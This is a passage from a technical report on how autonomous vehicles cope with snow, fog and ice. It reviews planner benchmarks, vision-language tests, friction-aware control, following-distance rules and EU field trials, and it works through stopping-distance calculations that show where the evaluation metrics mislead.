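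Those two sequences may also explain most of radar's overall lead on DSERT-RoLL. Heavy snow made up about 4% of the clips that Chowdhury and colleagues tested. If its share of the planner test is similar, radar's gain of 6.35 to 15.72 m in heavy snow would add about 0.25 to 0.63 m to its overall gain, which was only 0.16 to 0.56 m. The point-by-point planner gained only 0.16 m overall, so it probably did slightly better with the camera in clear weather.

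Chowdhury and colleagues call a forecast better or worse only when at least three sequences contribute to the comparison, so they drew no conclusion about heavy snow. By that standard, radar's smaller gain in fog is the stronger finding. The 20 comparisons are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones would be, because all four planners were tested on the same few recordings.

Path error doesn't show what the camera-only planners did wrong in the snow either. Suppose snow covers the camera of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the planner brakes at 2 m/s² until the car stops. If the recorded driver carried on at 10 m/s, the path error is 12.5 m, which is within the range of the reductions in path error that radar brought in heavy snow. These planners probably didn't stop on purpose, since they learned from drivers who kept going. But a planner that sensibly stopped when it lost its camera could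 score as badly as one that left the road.

### Adding weather to existing recordings

Because heavy snow is hard to record, researchers also use software to add weather to existing recordings. nuScenes-C does this with the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. It applies 27 kinds of corruption, including snow, rain and fog, at five levels of severity. Researchers can compare results on the same scenes with and without the added weather, so they don't have to rely on two snowy drives.

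The artificial weather changes only the sensor data. The recorded driver did not slow down for fog added later, so a planner that does slow down moves away from the recorded path. The added snow also doesn't make the road slippery, so a plan that would make a real car skid can pass the test.

Two recent papers use nuScenes-C to show that their planners cope with bad weather. *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that models how nearby road users interact with the car. *DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to propose a variety of paths and rewarded for keeping clear of obstacles. Both papers report a collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would hit another road user at its recorded position. The table gives the average of the rates at one, two and three seconds.

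| Planner | Original recordings | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.36% |
| MomAD, another existing planner | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.19% |
| GraphWorld | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| DIVER | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.15% |

The artificial weather roughly doubled the collision rates of GraphWorld and DIVER and quadrupled SparseDrive's. MomAD had already achieved most of the improvement over SparseDrive.

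The differences between the best planners are very small. The 150 scenes contain about 6,000 test moments. If each planner made one plan per moment, the fog figures correspond to about 22 collisions for SparseDrive, ten for GraphWorld and nine for DIVER. SparseDrive's gap from the other two is fairly convincing, but the one-collision difference between GraphWorld and DIVER could easily be chance.

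### Conflicting figures for the same planner

Both teams use SparseDrive as a baseline, but they appear to disagree about its collision rates in snow, rain and fog. The GraphWorld paper gives 0.30%, 0.31% and 0.36%, while the discussion in the DIVER paper gives 0.17%, 0.35% and 0.32%.

The discrepancy is within the DIVER paper, between its results table and its discussion. The table gives the same SparseDrive figures as the GraphWorld paper, including the rates at one, two and three seconds. Its averages are also correct. For snow, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.50 average 0.30. The table is therefore more likely to be right, and the figures in the discussion may be left over from an earlier draft.

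The same discussion gives DIVER's rates as 0.09%, 0.15% and 0.21%, which do not match its table either. Compared with GraphWorld's table, these rates would mean that DIVER has about half as many collisions in snow but more in fog. The two tables, however, show DIVER with slightly lower collision rates in snow and fog and an equal rate in rain.

GraphWorld's team says its planner has the lowest average collision rates in all three kinds of weather. However, the paper's weather table leaves out DIVER, which did as well or better, even though other tables in the paper include it.

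The matching SparseDrive figures are also not independent confirmation, because Ziying Song is first author of both papers and the later one may reuse the earlier results. To settle which planner is best, a different team would need to run them all on the same altered recordings with the same scoring code. That comparison would still cover only how the planners handle altered sensor data, since the other road users follow their recorded paths.

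### Recognising what the sensors cannot detect

To slow down for fog, a system first has to recognise what the fog may be hiding. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and which some researchers use for driving. It contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about recordings from the K-Radar dataset, which include real rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models received camera images along with lidar and radar data drawn as overhead views.

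Some questions are about whether a particular sensor can detect an object fully, partly or not at all, or which sensor gives the most reliable view of it. In others, the model must choose a cautious action, identify the greatest risk or judge whether a planned path is safe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | What a sensor can detect | Most reliable sensor | Cautious action | Greatest risk | Safety of a path |
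|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 19.4 | 92.2 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 27.7 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 34.2 | 44.1 | 99.8 | 60.1 | 79.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model | 12.2 | 8.2 | 99.6 | 56.8 | 42.5 |
| ObsDrive, trained by Yan and colleagues | 66.3 | 46.6 | 99.4 | 61.3 | 99.0 |

Most models nearly always chose a cautious action, but they were much worse at identifying what was hidden or where the danger was. A model could get most of the action questions right by always picking the most cautious answer. On the road, a vehicle that did this would often stop needlessly, as the Waymo car did when it blocked traffic beside shallow water in Austin.

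The low scores for choosing the most reliable sensor are particularly concerning. In the heavy snow of the DSERT-RoLL recordings, the camera image is blank, so a planner should ignore it and rely on radar. GPT-5 chose the right sensor in fewer than one case in five.

Seven of the 11 existing models in Yan and colleagues' table of results by weather did best at recognising what a sensor can detect when there was rain, sleet, snow or fog. This contradicts the paper's statement that most models do best in normal weather. The models also often misjudge what a sensor can detect on clear days, so bad weather may not be the main cause of their errors.

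ObsDrive's results also call for some caution. Its base model judged the safety of paths correctly 52% of the time. Training on normal-weather examples alone raised this to 98%, but raised the score for identifying risks by less than 3 points. Some of the paths in the questions are artificial, so ObsDrive may have learned to recognise how the team constructed the unsafe ones. Testing it on unsafe paths from real near misses would help rule this out.

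The models date from late 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because the team used it to refine the questions and labels before people checked them. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the scores measure how well a model would drive in a closed-loop test.

### How a good score can end in a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s in fog when a stopped vehicle becomes visible 40 m ahead. The recorded driver brakes at 3 m/s² and stops just in time. The table uses the six-second path error from *Radar2Plan* to compare the driver with two planners, one that brakes slightly less and one that brakes harder.

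| Path | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Path error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 3.0 m/s² | 37.5 m | 0 m | Stops 2.5 m short |
| Gentler plan | 2.7 m/s² | 41.7 m | 1.8 m | Hits the vehicle at 3 m/s |
| Harder plan | 4.0 m/s² | 28.1 m | 5.0 m | Stops 12 m short |

The gentler plan crashes, yet its path error is lower than any of the averages given earlier for camera and radar planners. The harder plan leaves the most room but has nearly three times the error. Path error is the same whether a plan puts the car a metre too far forward or a metre too far back, but only the forward error brings the car closer to the stopped vehicle.

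The gentler plan hits the vehicle after 4.4 seconds, so a collision check would catch this crash if it covered at least that much time. The nuScenes-C results for GraphWorld and DIVER cover only the first three seconds.

An open-loop test resets the car to the recorded position and speed before each new plan, so it cannot show whether a planner that braked too gently at first would brake harder when it planned again. On the road, a planner that always brakes 10% too gently when approaching a stopped vehicle would start each new plan closer to that vehicle and moving faster than the recorded driver was.

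The measure also doesn't account for grip. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car could brake at no more than about 2 m/s² and would need 57 m to stop, so it could not follow any of the three paths. If a computer adds snow to the recording, the planner can still get a perfect score by copying the driver's braking on the original road.

A recorded driver may have driven unsafely even without crashing. By the earlier calculation, a truck with 50 m of visibility on a wet road should go no faster than about 16 m/s. Suppose the recorded driver stays at 22 m/s and happens to meet no obstacle. A planner that slows steadily to 16 m/s over the six seconds gets a path error of 6.3 m, while one that copies the driver gets zero. A planner trained on such a recording learns to drive too fast in fog, and gets a better score for doing so when tested on it.

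Recordings also come only from trips that somebody decided to make. They can show how a person drove through a snowstorm, but not when a dispatcher kept a truck at the depot, so they cannot be used to test the decision whether to set out.

Song and colleagues argue in the DIVER paper that distance from a single recorded path is a poor measure of planners that propose several reasonable paths. They have an interest in this argument because their own planner is designed to propose several paths, but their results support it. On the Bench2Drive benchmark, DIVER had a larger average path error than SparseDrive (1.05 m against 0.87 m) but a higher driving score in closed-loop simulation (49.2 against 44.5).

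## Adjusting speed and steering to grip and visibility in simulation

In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a closed-loop simulation to test whether slowing down for snow would have kept a car on the road, which an open-loop test cannot show. Their car adjusts its limits on braking, steering and following distance to the conditions in its camera image. Engineers usually fix such limits in advance, but limits strict enough for ice make a car needlessly slow on dry asphalt, and looser ones are dangerous on ice.

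### From a camera image to driving limits

Every two seconds, a vision-language model classifies an image from the front camera by road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), time (day or night) and artificial lighting (none, partial or strong). Yang and colleagues chose categories because these models are better at classifying scenes than at estimating exact numbers.

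The surface label sets the friction coefficient, μ, at 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow. The other labels set a visibility score between 0 and 1, the average of separate scores for weather, time of day and, at night, lighting.

A controller uses the two numbers to steer, accelerate and brake through model predictive control (MPC). Twenty times a second, it predicts the car's motion a short way ahead, finds commands that stay within the limits and carries out the first one. The language model takes 1.18 seconds per image, so it runs separately, and the controller uses the latest labels instead of waiting for new ones.

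The language model is Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Before extra training, it got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images. After training on 8,448 labelled images from the simulator, it got all four right in 98.3% of test images and the road surface right in 99.4%.

### The gap to the car ahead

The limit on following distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua presented the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted rules that engineers could prove safe, because test driving takes too long. They estimated that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, and that any change to the software would mean starting again.

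One of the rules is not to hit the car in front. Suppose a car travels at speed v behind another at speed v_L. In the worst case, the car in front brakes suddenly at up to b_L. The car behind accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder. It can stop without a collision if the gap is at least:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

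A car that starts with a safe gap, and brakes whenever the gap becomes too short, will not hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. The proof is that a collision cannot begin from a safe gap, and braking when the gap is unsafe ends in either a safe gap or a standstill. The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_L. Assuming unlimited braking would avoid this problem, but the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible.

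Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that the values could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that at 25 m/s, a car that can brake at 0.6 g needs a gap of about 40 m behind a car that can brake at 1 g. On ice, where the following car might brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 m.

VLM-CASE sets the rear car's braking deceleration, b, to μg (the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration), or to the limit of the brakes if that is lower. For example, suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, the rear car holds its speed for half a second before braking, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is 8 m if the road is labelled dry, 22 m if it is labelled wet and 51 m if it is labelled snow.

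Poor visibility adds a margin to this gap. With a visibility score of o, the margin is:

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here d₀ and τ set the size of the margin, and α is greater than 0 and no more than 1. Yang and colleagues write that a moderate loss of visibility adds only a little to the margin, but an exponent below 1 has the opposite effect. If α is 0.5, a fall in the score from 1 to 0.75 adds half of the full margin. In their results, the average gap likewise grew from 24 m to 39 m when the score fell from 1 to 0.83, and reached only 48 m on the darkest night. The formula may be better than the behaviour they describe, because adding most of the margin early is more cautious.

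### Sharing grip between braking and steering

Because braking and cornering share the same grip, one limit covers both the car's acceleration or braking, a_x, and its cornering acceleration, a_y:

a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

For example, a car that follows a curve with a 100 m radius at 12 m/s needs a cornering acceleration of v²/r, or 1.44 m/s². On snow with a μ of 0.2, the total acceleration available for cornering and braking is 1.96 m/s². That leaves √(1.96² − 1.44²), or 1.33 m/s², for braking. The table shows how quickly the remainder shrinks at higher speeds.

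| Speed | Used for cornering | Left for braking | Braking distance on a straight road | Braking distance in the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0.64 m/s² | 1.85 m/s² | 16 m | 17 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.00 m/s² | 1.69 m/s² | 25 m | 27 m |
| 12 m/s | 1.44 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² | 37 m | 41 m |
| 14 m/s | 1.96 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² | 50 m | 76 m |

The distances in the curve account for the car being able to brake gradually harder as it slows, because it needs less grip for cornering. At 14 m/s it can hardly brake at first, so it needs to slow down before the curve. VLM-CASE does this by penalising plans that would use too much of the available grip in the curve ahead. A separate rule keeps the car in its lane by accounting for how far it could drift before the steering corrects it.

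The following-distance formula assumes that the car can use all of μg to brake, even in a curve. At 14 m/s on this curve, it therefore allows 50 m for braking when the car needs 76 m. The following distance may include some slack if the formula also assumes that the car in front can brake harder than the snow allows. But the guarantee doesn't hold in every curve, even when the labels are correct.

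Koopman and colleagues found another problem with the original formula, which compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s with good brakes (8 m/s²) approaches one at 15 m/s that can brake at no more than 2 m/s². If the faster car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate during that time, the formula gives a safe gap of 15 m. The car needs 29 m, because with less it would hit the other car while both were still moving. They added a correction for such cases. VLM-CASE uses the original formula, so it should assume that the car ahead can brake hard.

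### The simulated drives

Yang and colleagues ran 66 scenarios three times each in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The routes were 350 m long in a city and 1,000 m long on a map with highway sections, and target speeds ranged from 40 to 90 km/h. In 18 scenarios the car drove alone on a dry, wet or snowy road. In 30 it followed a car at a steady speed at different levels of visibility, and in the other 18 the car ahead braked hard to a stop.

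The simulations compared VLM-CASE with a standard controller without the adjustable limits and with VLM-MPC, an existing controller in which a language model adjusts settings such as speed and following distance. They also included three other versions of VLM-CASE. One kept the safety limits fixed at good-weather values, one adjusted only for grip, and one adjusted only for visibility.

A run counted as a success if the car completed the route in its lane, or stopped at a safe distance when the car ahead braked. The full method succeeded in every run. The table gives the success rates when the car ahead braked, each based on 18 runs.

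| Controller | Dry road, clear day | Wet road, heavy rain at night | Snowy road, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| VLM-MPC | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Limits fixed for good weather | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| Visibility adjustment only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Grip adjustment only | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Full VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with VLM-MPC is less fair than it looks, because the original version controls only speed and Yang and colleagues had to add a basic steering controller. In all of its failures, the car left its lane or lost its heading. It drove too fast for the curves, but a better steering controller might have prevented some of the failures.

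When the car drove alone on snow, the standard controller and the one with fixed limits each completed six of 18 runs. Both succeeded at the lowest speed on each map and failed at every higher speed. Because all three repeats of each scenario had the same outcome, each controller's 18 runs are closer to six independent results.

The full method completed all 18 of these runs by slowing down before curves. It averaged 44 km/h, about a quarter slower than its 59 km/h on a dry road, though Yang and colleagues call the reduction modest. At its closest, the car was on average 18 cm from the edge of its lane, so it completed some runs with little room to spare.

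### Why the car needs both adjustments

On snow, the main danger was sliding out of the lane. A car that adjusted only for visibility kept a longer gap but still assumed dry-road grip, so it braked and steered too hard and failed in half its runs. Adjusting for grip prevented all of these failures.

In the rain, the car had more grip but worse visibility. Visibility affected whether the car stayed in its lane because it determined how hard it had to brake. With only the grip adjustment, the car followed more closely and had to brake harder when the car ahead stopped. In one run, the hard braking left too little grip for steering, and the car lost its heading. A longer gap let it brake gently, which left more for steering. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² has 1.8 m/s² left for steering, while one that brakes at 2 m/s² has 3.4 m/s².

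The evidence is much stronger for the grip adjustment, which prevented nine failures on snow, than for the visibility adjustment. On the wet road, the car succeeded in 17 of 18 runs (94%) with the grip adjustment alone, the same as with no adjustment. Adding the visibility adjustment prevented one failure, which could be chance. The safety margin is better evidence of its benefit. Yang and colleagues measured how long the car would have taken to hit the car ahead if both had kept their current speeds. The shortest such time in each run averaged 4.6 seconds with the visibility adjustment alone and 2.9 seconds with the grip adjustment alone.

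In the 30 steady-speed scenarios, VLM-CASE lengthened the gap in poor visibility. Every controller completed every run, so these scenarios don't show that the longer gap prevents crashes.

### When a label or its value is wrong

The safety guarantee depends on the car having at least as much grip as the controller assumes. This was almost certain in the simulator because Yang and colleagues had calibrated the three friction values to match CARLA's roads. The language model was also trained and tested on images from the same simulator.

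Real images are harder to classify. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes models that label images from New York State's roadside cameras. It reports 81.5% accuracy on cameras that were not in the training data, even though the models also used weather forecasts. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), an earlier Qwen model recognised every snowy highway scene but mistook some rainy ones for clear weather. In VLM-CASE, that mistake would raise the visibility score and shorten the following distance.

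The model produces 1,800 sets of labels an hour. If it misclassified the road surface in 0.57% of them, as it did in the simulated test images, it would make about ten such errors an hour. The software could ignore a label until the next image confirmed it, but it would then take longer to respond to real snow.

Black ice is difficult for VLM-CASE because the system has no label for ice, and a thin, clear layer can look like wet or dry asphalt. *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* reports that black ice was involved in 3,944 accidents and 95 deaths in South Korea between 2019 and 2023, and that thermal cameras have difficulty distinguishing ice from cold asphalt because they measure only surface temperature.

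Kurczyński and Zuska (2022) measured the effect with a minibus on summer tyres in *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*. From about 50 km/h, it stopped in 12.4 m on dry asphalt and 46.4 m on black ice, which implies a μ of about 0.21 on the ice. The table compares this with what VLM-CASE would assume under each label.

| Label | Assumed μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed in a 100 m radius curve |
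|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 12 m | 28 m/s |
| Wet | 0.4 | 25 m | 20 m/s |
| Snow | 0.2 | 49 m | 14 m/s |
| Black ice, as measured | 0.21 | 46 m | 14 m/s |

If the model labelled this ice as wet, the controller would calculate about half the stopping distance the car needed. The car might also enter the curve at 16 m/s, which is within the controller's limits but too fast for the ice. Labelling the ice as snow would have been safe, so the car already has a suitable setting and lacks only a way to detect when to use it.

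The friction value assigned to a correct label can also be wrong. Kurczyński and Zuska cite measured coefficients of 0.18 to 0.31 on snow and 0.06 to 0.17 on mixed snow and ice. At a μ of 0.1, the car in the earlier example would slide out of the curve at 12 m/s even without braking. The value for wet roads, by contrast, may be too low, since the minibus stopped in 11.1 m on wet asphalt without puddles, about the same as on the dry road.

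Koopman and colleagues recommend using more than what the sensors can detect on the road to account for hidden ice. If the temperature is below freezing and there has been recent rain or snow, the system should assume there are patches of ice. It should also slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, because a bridge freezes before the road around it. A car needs a thermometer, weather data and a map to follow these rules, but it doesn't have to detect ice. It will sometimes slow down on a road that is only wet.

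### What the simulator left out

CARLA has no built-in snow, so Yang and colleagues laid a snow texture over the road and reduced the road's friction. A real snowy road can have cleared wheel tracks with ice beside them, so a car can lose grip by moving slightly sideways. A single label for the whole image cannot describe both surfaces.

The tests also simulated snow only on the ground. The weather labels do not include snowfall, and the snow tests with a braking car took place on a clear night with strong lighting. None of the tests reproduced the conditions in the DSERT-RoLL recordings, where heavy snow blanked out the camera.

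Each scenario had the same surface throughout, so the tests did not cover a label change during a drive. If snow comes into view just after the camera has taken an image, the controller may not receive the new label for about three seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 80 m. If the car is already in the 100 m curve at 16 m/s when the new label arrives, cornering needs 2.56 m/s² but the new limit is 1.96 m/s², so no combination of steering and braking can keep the car both in its lane and within the limit.

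The visibility score can understate the effect of dense daytime fog. Because the score is an average and daylight counts as ideal, dense fog in the daytime can never bring it below 0.5. Fog that hides everything could therefore count as only half as bad as the worst possible visibility.

A more serious problem is that visibility affects only the gap to a car that the system has already detected. The formulas don't lower the car's speed in fog when the road appears empty. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, a vehicle with 50 m of visibility on a wet road should go no faster than about 16 m/s, but VLM-CASE could continue at 25 m/s and then encounter a stopped car. The tests did not include this situation, because there was always a vehicle ahead when visibility was poor. A speed limit based on visibility distance would be a simple improvement.

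### Training a controller to cope with disturbances

*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller to keep a car in its lane on slippery roads. In this method, software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The reward falls when the car drifts from the centre of its lane or makes excessive control movements.

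During training, a second network, the opponent, learns to interfere with the controller. The car combines 90% of the controller's command with 10% of the opponent's. If the controller steers left by 0.2 on a scale where 1 is full lock, and the opponent steers fully right, the car steers left by only 0.08. The controller has to learn to tolerate these disturbances, which stand in for slipping tyres and other uncertainties.

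The team added artificial snowflakes to the camera images and removed some lane markings, then tested four controllers on 50 random routes in CARLA. A standard reinforcement-learning controller had a typical error of 0.42 m from the centre of the lane. Adding the opponent reduced this to 0.34 m. A version that also had a memory of earlier moments reached 0.27 m, and one that learned directly from the camera image, with a mechanism to emphasise the image's most useful parts, reached 0.23 m.

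The roads in these tests were not very slippery. Aghdasian and colleagues used a μ of 0.6 for training and 0.5 for testing, so their snow has more grip than VLM-CASE's wet road. In the 100 m curve, a car could reach 22 m/s at a μ of 0.5 but only 14 m/s at 0.2. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the controller would drive on real snow with a μ of 0.2 to 0.3.

A small lane error doesn't always mean safer driving. In the VLM-CASE tests on snow, the controllers that kept leaving the road averaged about 0.05 m of error, compared with 0.20 m for the full method. Those controllers' runs ended when they left the lane, so their average covered mostly the easy driving beforehand. Aghdasian and colleagues also ended a run after a crash or lane change, and their results table doesn't give the number of completed routes.

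They also tried the controllers on a small robot car, on a track made of tatami mats with artificial snow and patches of oil. The controllers first needed further training on real drives. The version that learns directly from images followed the track more steadily and recovered better from disturbances. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but not that it would work on a truck on a snowy highway.

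### Estimating grip from the wheels

*Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates grip while the car is driving. When a car accelerates, its driven wheels turn slightly faster than its speed over the ground requires. This difference, called slip, produces the force that moves the car. As slip increases, the force levels off sooner on a slippery road than on a dry one. The software compares the car's measured acceleration with the acceleration its tyre model predicts, then corrects its grip estimate.

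The tyre model no longer fits once the tyres are close to sliding. When extra slip produces too little extra force, the software stops learning from the data and lowers its grip estimate in steps, because a sudden drop could leave the planner with limits that the car already exceeds, as with the car that meets snow in a curve. The planner updates the path and speed 50 times a second, and a faster controller follows the planned speed.

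In a detailed simulation, the car drove a 2.4 km racetrack as fast as it could. After a short dry start, μ varied between 0.3 and 0.8 from section to section. The table compares the method with three controllers that assumed a fixed μ.

| Controller | Assumed μ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1.0 | Crashed after 200 m |
| Wet road | 0.6 | Crashed after 262 m |
| Icy road | 0.3 | Finished in 202.7 seconds |
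| Continuous estimate | 1.0 at the start, then updated | Finished in 153.2 seconds |

The method started with the same wrong assumption as the dry-road controller but corrected it in time. Its largest distance from the intended path was 0.77 m, almost the same as the icy-road controller's 0.78 m. Estimating grip therefore let the car drive faster than always assuming an icy road did, without making it follow the path less accurately.

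The method's mathematical guarantee covers only how closely the car keeps to its planned speed, not whether it stays in its lane or avoids other vehicles. Driving as fast as possible also gives the software much information about grip, whereas a truck cruising gently on a straight road could have a wrong estimate until it had to brake.

### What each method needs to know in advance

Each method replaces a fixed friction value with other assumptions.

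| Method | What it needs beforehand | Range of μ in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-CASE | A correct friction value for each label, the shape of the road, and how hard the car ahead can brake | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Robust reinforcement learning | Training on conditions similar to those it will meet | 0.5 |
| Estimating grip from the wheels | The lowest and highest possible grip, a tyre model and the shape of the road | 0.3 to 1.0 |

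Zhou and colleagues assume that μ is at least 0.2, so their method would not cover the mixed snow and ice that Kurczyński and Zuska describe. The reinforcement-learning controller does not need a friction value while driving, but it has no explicit way to detect that a road is more slippery than those it was trained on.

VLM-CASE and the wheel-based method could complement each other. A camera can show snow before the car reaches it, and wheel slip can correct a wrong label once the car is on the slippery surface. To be cautious, the controller could use the lower grip estimate, but it would still not detect the first patch of black ice before the car reached it.

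Information from other vehicles could provide that warning, and European researchers have tested grip prediction on real roads. CARIAD's *Connected fleet reveals invisible black ice hotspots* (2026) reports that friction data from more than two million connected Volkswagen Group cars revealed black-ice hotspots in Germany in early 2026. Slipperiness varied widely even within single districts of Munich and Berlin, so a citywide warning would slow many vehicles unnecessarily. Without recent data from other vehicles, a truck would have to slow down based only on temperature and recent rain.

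## European trials of weather-aware vehicles in rain, fog and snow

ROADVIEW, an EU-funded research project (2022 to 2026), adjusted a real vehicle's speed to suit road grip and visibility, as VLM-CASE did in a simulator. Another EU project, AWARD (2021 to 2024), tested driverless freight vehicles at a port, an airport, a factory route and a forklift test site. ROADVIEW's researchers explained how their vehicle makes decisions in bad weather but published few driving results. AWARD's researchers published more about how often their vehicles stopped or needed help.

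### From grip and visibility to a speed limit

Tarkiainen's slides from the Finnish research centre VTT, *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*, describe the software in the centre's test vehicle, Martti. The vehicle has four cameras covering every direction and a lidar on the roof. One program predicts how slippery the road ahead is, and another estimates visibility. The software then calculates a braking distance, and a limiter caps the vehicle's speed and acceleration.

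The slides don't give the limiter's formula, but the stopping-distance formula from the start of the report implies a limit of about 12 m/s (27 mph) with 50 m of visibility, a predicted μ of 0.2 and a one-second response time. Unlike VLM-CASE's adjustment for fog, this limit applies even when the road looks empty.

A separate program, the supervisor, compares grip and visibility with the vehicle's operating limits. If conditions fall outside those limits, it orders a safe stop, according to *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?*, a talk by Aksoy, the project's coordinator. Neither set of slides gives the thresholds.

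The supervisor may have very little time. Aksoy shows sensor data from two moments 8.5 seconds apart, between which wet, sticky snow badly degraded the lidar and visibly affected the camera, while the radar deteriorated more gradually. A car travelling at 80 km/h on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2 takes about 11 seconds to brake to a stop, so its sensors could fail before it stops. It would then have to finish braking using what it had detected earlier.

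### Speed advice and stop requests from the roadside

In January 2025 the project installed a roadside unit at Muonio, in northern Finland, where the temperature fell as low as −34 °C. Roadside units and vehicles exchange data about friction and visibility. The roadside system can also advise a speed or request a safe stop. Aksoy describes the vehicle pulling over to the shoulder in response to such a request.

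Advance warning greatly reduces how hard a vehicle must brake before it reaches ice. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s on a wet road and has to slow to 10 m/s before an icy bridge. If its own sensors detect the ice from 50 m away, it must brake at 5.3 m/s², but a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows only 3.9 m/s². If a roadside unit warns it 500 m ahead, braking at 0.5 m/s² is enough.

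A roadside unit could also have helped the haul trucks at Jimblebar. But a faulty unit could slow or stop every vehicle that passes. A vehicle that loses the data link gets no advice, so a cautious design would never treat a lack of advice as a sign that the road is safe.

### What the grip predictor's scores hide

The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute developed ROADVIEW's grip predictor, which combines camera images with lidar data. It predicts both a single grip value and a range of likely values. Tarkiainen reports that it identified the road's condition correctly 94.8% of the time and that 96.4% of grip measurements fell within its 95% intervals.

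The second result means the predictor's uncertainty estimates were about right on average. It doesn't show whether the intervals were narrow enough to be useful, because an interval from ice to dry asphalt would contain almost every measurement.

The slides also give a mean squared error of 0.0620. If this refers to the friction coefficient, the typical error is the square root, about 0.25, which is more than the difference between a wet road (0.4) and snow (0.2). The intervals would then need to extend roughly 0.5 either side of the prediction, too wide for setting a speed. If 0.062 is instead the typical error, mislabelled as a mean squared error, the intervals could be as narrow as 0.12 either side. That fits better with the high accuracy on road state, but the slides do not confirm it.

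Even a very small average error can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose a 2 km road is wet, with a μ of 0.4, except for 20 m of ice with a μ of 0.1. A predictor that misses the ice and is right everywhere else has these scores:

| Measure | Result for a predictor that misses all the ice |
|---|---|
| Road state correct | 99% |
| Average error in μ | 0.003 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0009 |
| Ice detected | 0% |

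The interval score has the same weakness. If 3.6% of measurements fall outside the intervals, they cover 72 m of this road, more than three times the length of the ice.

The effect of the mistake depends on where the ice is. A car that brakes in a straight line across the whole patch needs about 15 m more to stop. On a curve with a 100 m radius, a car travelling at 15 m/s has enough grip on the wet road but less than half the grip it needs on the ice. It would slide about 1.1 m outwards before reaching the end of the patch, which could put it in the next lane.

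More useful scores would be the share of icy stretches the predictor detects, how far ahead it detects them and how often it greatly overestimates grip. The limiter could also use the lower end of each interval. If the prediction is 0.4 and the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.52, planning for 0.28 means allowing 41 m instead of 29 m to brake from 15 m/s. The car would then drive more slowly whenever the interval was wide, but this would not help if the predictor gave a narrow interval around wet-road grip on an icy road.

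### Braking on a 12% descent

CORDIS's *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*, the project's official progress report on the EU's research-results site, includes a picture of VTT's vehicle in a braking test on a 12% downhill slope. It gives no stopping distance, but the expected one is easy to calculate. As in the Western Australian mining code, the gradient s reduces the grip left for slowing down:

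d = v²/(2g(μ − s))

The table gives the braking distance from 10 m/s (36 km/h), without the response time.

| μ | Flat road | 12% descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13 m | 18 m |
| 0.3 | 17 m | 28 m |
| 0.2 | 25 m | 64 m |
| 0.15 | 34 m | 170 m |
| 0.12 | 42 m | Does not stop |

Errors in predicted grip also add more to the stopping distance on the descent. If the true friction coefficient (μ) is 0.2 and the software predicts 0.26, the car stops 6 m later than expected on the flat but 27 m later on the descent. To stop within 50 m at a μ of 0.2, again with a one-second response, the car can travel at no more than 12 m/s on the flat or 8 m/s on the descent.

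When μ is 0.12 or less, braking cannot stop the car on the slope, so an order to make a safe stop there would come too late. The supervisor would have to stop the car before the descent, using a map of the gradient and information about grip further down the hill, which a roadside unit at the bottom could supply.

### Public roads, a winter track and a weather hall

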